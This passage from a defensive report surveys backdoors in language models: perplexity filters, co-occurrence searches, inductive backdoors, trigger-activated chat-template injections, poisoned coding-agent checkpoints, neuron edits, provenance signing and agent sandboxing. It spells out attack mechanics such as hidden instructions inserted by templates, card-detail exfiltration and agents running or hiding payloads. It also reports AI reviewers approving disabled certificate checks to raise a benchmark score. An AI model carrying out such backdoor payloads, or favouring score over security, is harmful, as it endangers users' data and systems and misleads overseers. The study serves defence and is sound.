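Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed the filter for unnatural words that several of the studies above tried on prompts. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) explains how it works. A small language model, GPT-2, calculates the perplexity of a text, then recalculates it with each word left out in turn. The score of word *i* is

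$$
s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x_{-i})
$$

where *x*₋ᵢ is the text without that word. Suppose "The delivery was cf late again" has a perplexity of 400, which falls to 90 without "cf". Then "cf" scores 310, while a word that belongs in the sentence scores around zero or less. The filter removes words that score above a threshold.

Defenders normally set the threshold using text they know to be clean. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) tests ONION on unknown data with a threshold of zero, which flags every word whose removal makes the text even slightly more predictable, including many words in ordinary writing.

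ONION was designed for cleaning prompts, but it has an advantage on training data because a developer can see whether the same word scores highly in many examples. A typing error scores highly once, whereas a planted string may do so in 200 unrelated examples.

The filter works best on a single odd word. If a trigger consists of ten unusual full stops and the filter treats each as a word, removing one leaves nine, and the text is hardly more natural. Triggers made of ordinary language are harder still to remove. Liu and colleagues used ONION to clean prompts for several backdoors. On news articles, it reduced the attack success rate of the two-part trigger to 26–50%, but their own emotional triggers still worked at least 98% of the time. Deleting words one at a time cannot isolate an angry tone, because no single word carries it.

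### Searches for strings that go with one kind of answer

A developer can extend the earlier search for repeated odd strings to ordinary words by looking for words that predict one kind of answer unusually well.

Screening training data is simplest for classifiers, because their training examples already have labels. *WeDef* (2022) describes a method called BFClass, which collects words that look out of place and keeps those that occur mostly with one label. It then deletes each suspicious word from the examples that contain it and checks whether the poisoned model changes its prediction. *BDMMT* (2023) points out that an earlier keyword search, BKI, has to inspect all the training data, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it.

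A chatbot's training data has no labels, so before searching for triggers the developer must sort the answers into categories such as refusals, criticism, insecure code and answers containing a web address. If only the poisoned examples have the suspicious kind of answer, the share of a word's examples with that answer is *m*/(*m* + *k*), the same ratio that determined how well a common word works as a trigger. A word too common for this search to find is therefore also a weak trigger, as long as the model ignores context. But real models use context. A company name may occur in thousands of harmless documents and still be a strong trigger inside a file path, so the search should also count combinations, such as a name next to a slash.

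Names stand out more in small datasets. Alpaca's training data had seven examples that mentioned Joe Biden, and the main attack by Yan and colleagues added 520, a 75-fold increase that a simple word count would reveal. But their smallest attack added 26, for a total of about 33, which a developer could easily mistake for normal variation.

Some triggers have no fixed wording. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* trained models to fix security flaws correctly, but to add one extra line when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models recognised the kernel from its file paths and coding style. The training data also included other C projects and other operating-system kernels, to keep the trigger specific to Linux. Because the extra line was always the same, a search for repeated text in the answers would find it, even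 though the prompts contain no secret word to search for.

The table shows what each method can be expected to find in training data.

| Trigger | Filter for improbable words | Search for co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Odd string | Yes, especially a single word | Yes |
| Phrase of ordinary words | Rarely | Yes, if it recurs with one kind of answer |
| Brand or person | No | Yes, if ordinary examples rarely mention the name |
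| Language, style or views of the user | Rarely | Only if the developer labels these features first |
| File path or company name | No | Sometimes, more easily through a repeated payload |
| Length or number of turns | No | Yes, if the search counts them |

Poison written as ordinary prose is the hardest for both methods to detect. A paragraph about a company's folders and setup scripts contains no improbable words, and pretraining text has no separate prompts and answers to compare. The company's name and the usual installation commands appear in many genuine documents. The most distinctive part of a poisoned document may be the attacker's web address, but an attacker can use several addresses.

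### Language models that grade each example

A language model can read each training example and rate how suspicious it is. Its rating depends mostly on the payload, so it can catch openly harmful answers whatever the trigger, as dataset monitoring did in the secret loyalty study. But it is likely to miss answers that are only subtly slanted.

Graders can also approve something harmful because it appears useful. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studied SICA, a coding agent that rewrites its own instructions to score better on a benchmark. The researchers built a benchmark that rewarded the agent for turning off certificate verification, which checks a website's identity. In both runs with the Qwen3.5-397B model, the agent adopted a rule to turn off verification within two generations of rewriting. With a clean benchmark, it made only harmless improvements.

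Three AI reviewers checked the changes. In the Qwen runs, all three supported making the rule universal to improve the score. They objected to its complexity and lack of testing, but not to the security risk. This is only indirect evidence about graders of training data, because the reviewers were judging an agent's instructions and could see that the rule raised its score. It still suggests that a grader should get a specific question, such as "Would this be safe on a real network?", and should not see how much an example improves performance.

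A grader and a word search are more useful together. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, and a grader flags half of them along with 1% of the clean ones. Only 50 of the roughly 1,050 flagged examples are poisoned, so reading them all would be tedious. But a trigger that occurs in every poisoned example and no clean ones would appear in 4.8% of the flagged examples, compared with 0.1% of the whole set. A search for words that are unusually common among the flagged examples could find it quickly.

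### Triggers that are not in the data

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both the trigger and the payload by generalising from other examples. In one experiment, a model acted like Donald Trump when given the trigger "45", which was not in its training data. Schneier (2026) reprints the paper's abstract in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, and readers quote more of the paper in the comments.

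Trump was the 45th president of the United States. The model probably learned from other examples that numbers stood for presidents, then used its knowledge from pretraining to fill in the missing one. Searching the fine-tuning data for "45" and Trump-like answers would therefore find nothing.

The payload can also be missing from the training data. In the experiment that made GPT-4.1 call itself Hitler, the data contained 90 facts, such as a liking for Wagner, that were each harmless and together did not uniquely identify him. A grader reading one example at a time would have no reason to reject any of them. Betley and colleagues conclude that filtering out malicious examples or looking for backdoors in the data would probably fail against such attacks.

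That conclusion is convincing for filters that judge examples one at a time. A grader that read many examples together might detect that the numbers correspond to presidents, or that the 90 facts fit one man. The developer could then test the finished model on cases missing from the data, such as the numbers of other presidents. This idea needs testing and works only if someone spots the pattern.

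An inductive backdoor also restricts the attacker to triggers that follow from a pattern the model can complete, which rules out random strings. Because the poisoned data looks harmless, the developer's best protection may be to control who can contribute data.

### Chat templates that add instructions

A downloaded model usually includes more than its weights. The Hacker News (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with its code. The chat template is code that users can easily mistake for a setting. It is a small program that turns a conversation into the single text a model reads, adding markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. GGUF, a popular file format for compressed models, stores the template in the file's metadata.

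Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered templates so that they checked the user's latest message for a phrase and added hidden instructions if they found it:

$$
T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \oplus T(m) & \text{if the trigger is in the latest user message} \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here *m* is the conversation, *T* is the original template, *T′* is the altered template, and *π* is the hidden instruction, which ⊕ places at the start of the prompt. The attack leaves the weights unchanged. The model itself is sound and follows an instruction that appears to come from the application's owner. In this respect, the attack resembles a prompt injection distributed with the model.

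The trigger condition is a line of code in the template, so only the complete phrase activates it. Otherwise, the model receives exactly the same text as it would with the original template. A scanner that looks for backdoors in the weights won't detect this one because it is in the template.

The researchers tested 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on factual questions and on requests where a link would be plausible. They also tested three models as agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The triggers were polite requests a real user might make, such as "please answer precisely".

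| Measure | Normal conditions | Altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Attacker's link, visible | 0% | About 90% |
| Attacker's link, in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Attacker's link, encoded | 0% | 67% |
| Agent carried out the attacker's task, GPT-OSS-20B | At most 0.8% | 68.9% |
| The same, Mistral-8B | At most 0.8% | 60.9% |
| The same, Qwen3-8B | At most 0.8% | 19.2% |

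Neither the altered template nor the trigger affected accuracy much on its own. Results were similar across four programs for running models. In the successful attacks on Qwen3-8B, the model's reasoning explicitly gave the hidden instruction priority. In most of the failed attacks, the reasoning either covered only the user's task or ran out of space before it finished, so the model's low score is not a sign of caution.

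In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent's template contained a backdoor triggered by the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on any checkout page. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that didn't reach the checkout.

Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack, because they examine user messages and outside documents rather than the template's own output. On a second benchmark, a warning instruction reduced the attack success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. Hugging Face's security scans look for malware and unsafe code. The template contained neither, so the scans did not flag the altered files.

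### Reading or replacing the template

Unlike weights, a template is readable text. The added block was less than ten lines long, though some templates run to hundreds of lines. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing a downloaded template with the one the model's original developer published, which makes an addition easy to see. Disguising the trigger phrase, for example by encoding it, could defeat a scanner that looks for typical backdoor code, but the comparison would still show the added text.

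Replacing the template with the official one is even simpler, because the user doesn't have to understand the suspicious code. The condition and the instruction are both in the template, so replacing it removes the whole backdoor if the weights are untouched. If the payload disappears after the replacement, the template was the cause; otherwise, the tester should suspect the weights.

Fogel and colleagues consider the comparison impractical at scale because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, and each change would raise an alarm. This is less of a problem for a single user than for a platform, because the user can start from the official template and reapply any changes. Even for a platform, the task may be manageable. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes per template, one person could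 read them all in about 13 working weeks.

A company that logs its model's input should do so after the template has run, because a log of the user's messages alone would not include a hidden instruction that the template adds.

### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

Replacing the template does not remove a backdoor in the weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft published on 12 November, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Three of the researchers also worked with Syros and colleagues on the backdoors triggered by keywords in tool results, and those experiments measured what a user would notice after downloading a poisoned checkpoint.

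Planting the backdoor made the models worse at programming. The researchers then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks to restore their skill. The table shows average scores on two programming benchmarks and the attack success rate.

| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, clean | 31.0% | 42.9% | |
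| With backdoor | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| After 12 steps of further training | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion parameters, clean | 40.9% | 54.3% | |
| With backdoor | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| After 22 steps of further training | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The smaller model scored higher than the original on one benchmark, which would give people a reason to download it. Syros and colleagues say that the further training recovered most or all of the lost performance, but the larger model's scores hardly improved. Its results look better only when the researchers leave out tasks it failed to finish in time. Low scores would not reveal the backdoor anyway, because fine-tuning on clean data can lower scores too. The researchers cite work in which it lowered the scores of small coding models by about five points.

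The backdoor also worked in agent programs that the attacker had not trained it for. In Claude Code, the program used in training, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one. These rates fell to 74% and 77% in Pi, and to 37% and 63% in Codex, which expects commands in a different form. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know exactly which program a victim will use.

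Syros and colleagues recommend testing a model in the software it will run in, keeping records of its origin, running it in an isolated environment and giving it minimal permissions. The last three measures are needed as backup to behavioural tests, because a test without the keyword would have found almost nothing.

### Records of origin

Two days before *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presented Lazarus, the attack that edits a few neurons directly. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a version triggered by a "connection refused" error. An 8-billion-parameter agent worked normally on a server for three turns, then issued a command to download and run an outside script when it encountered the error.

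In Lazarus, the attacker changes only the stored weights, so screening the training data or replacing the template would not catch it. Changing the weights takes little computing power but requires permission to alter the file. As Help Net Security reports, an attacker could get that permission through a compromised account, development system or storage service, so a company's own models are at risk too. Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after every update.

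That comparison is possible only if the company knows which model the checkpoint came from and has an unaltered copy. A useful record would therefore identify the base model, datasets, training code and template, and include a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. If the developer also signs the hash, users can check that nobody has altered the file since it was signed.

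According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report, Microsoft is developing such signatures for Foundry, its platform for AI models, along with origin checks and a rule that admits only trusted publishers. Fogel and colleagues note that GGUF files currently circulate without signatures or records of who has handled them.

Model developers often publish only the full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed files that most people use. Compression changes the weights, so a compressed file's hash won't match the original's. A company can avoid relying on a volunteer by downloading the signed original and compressing it itself.

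A valid signature shows who published a file and that it hasn't changed, but not that it is safe. The publisher may have planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. If someone later discovers that a dataset is poisoned, its users can check the record of training data to find every model trained on it.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Microsoft also recommends limiting the damage from a backdoor that gets past every check. It advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolated environments and restricting their access to outside networks. A person should approve high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions.

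Restricting network access would block two of the three payloads that Syros and colleagues tested. It would not stop the third, which deletes the project, so the agent should work on a copy. Human approval works only if the person sees the command itself, because some of the payloads ran alongside the requested work and the agent's final reply could omit them.

None of these limits helps against a backdoor that slants advice about a brand or politician, because the payload is an ordinary answer that needs no special permission.
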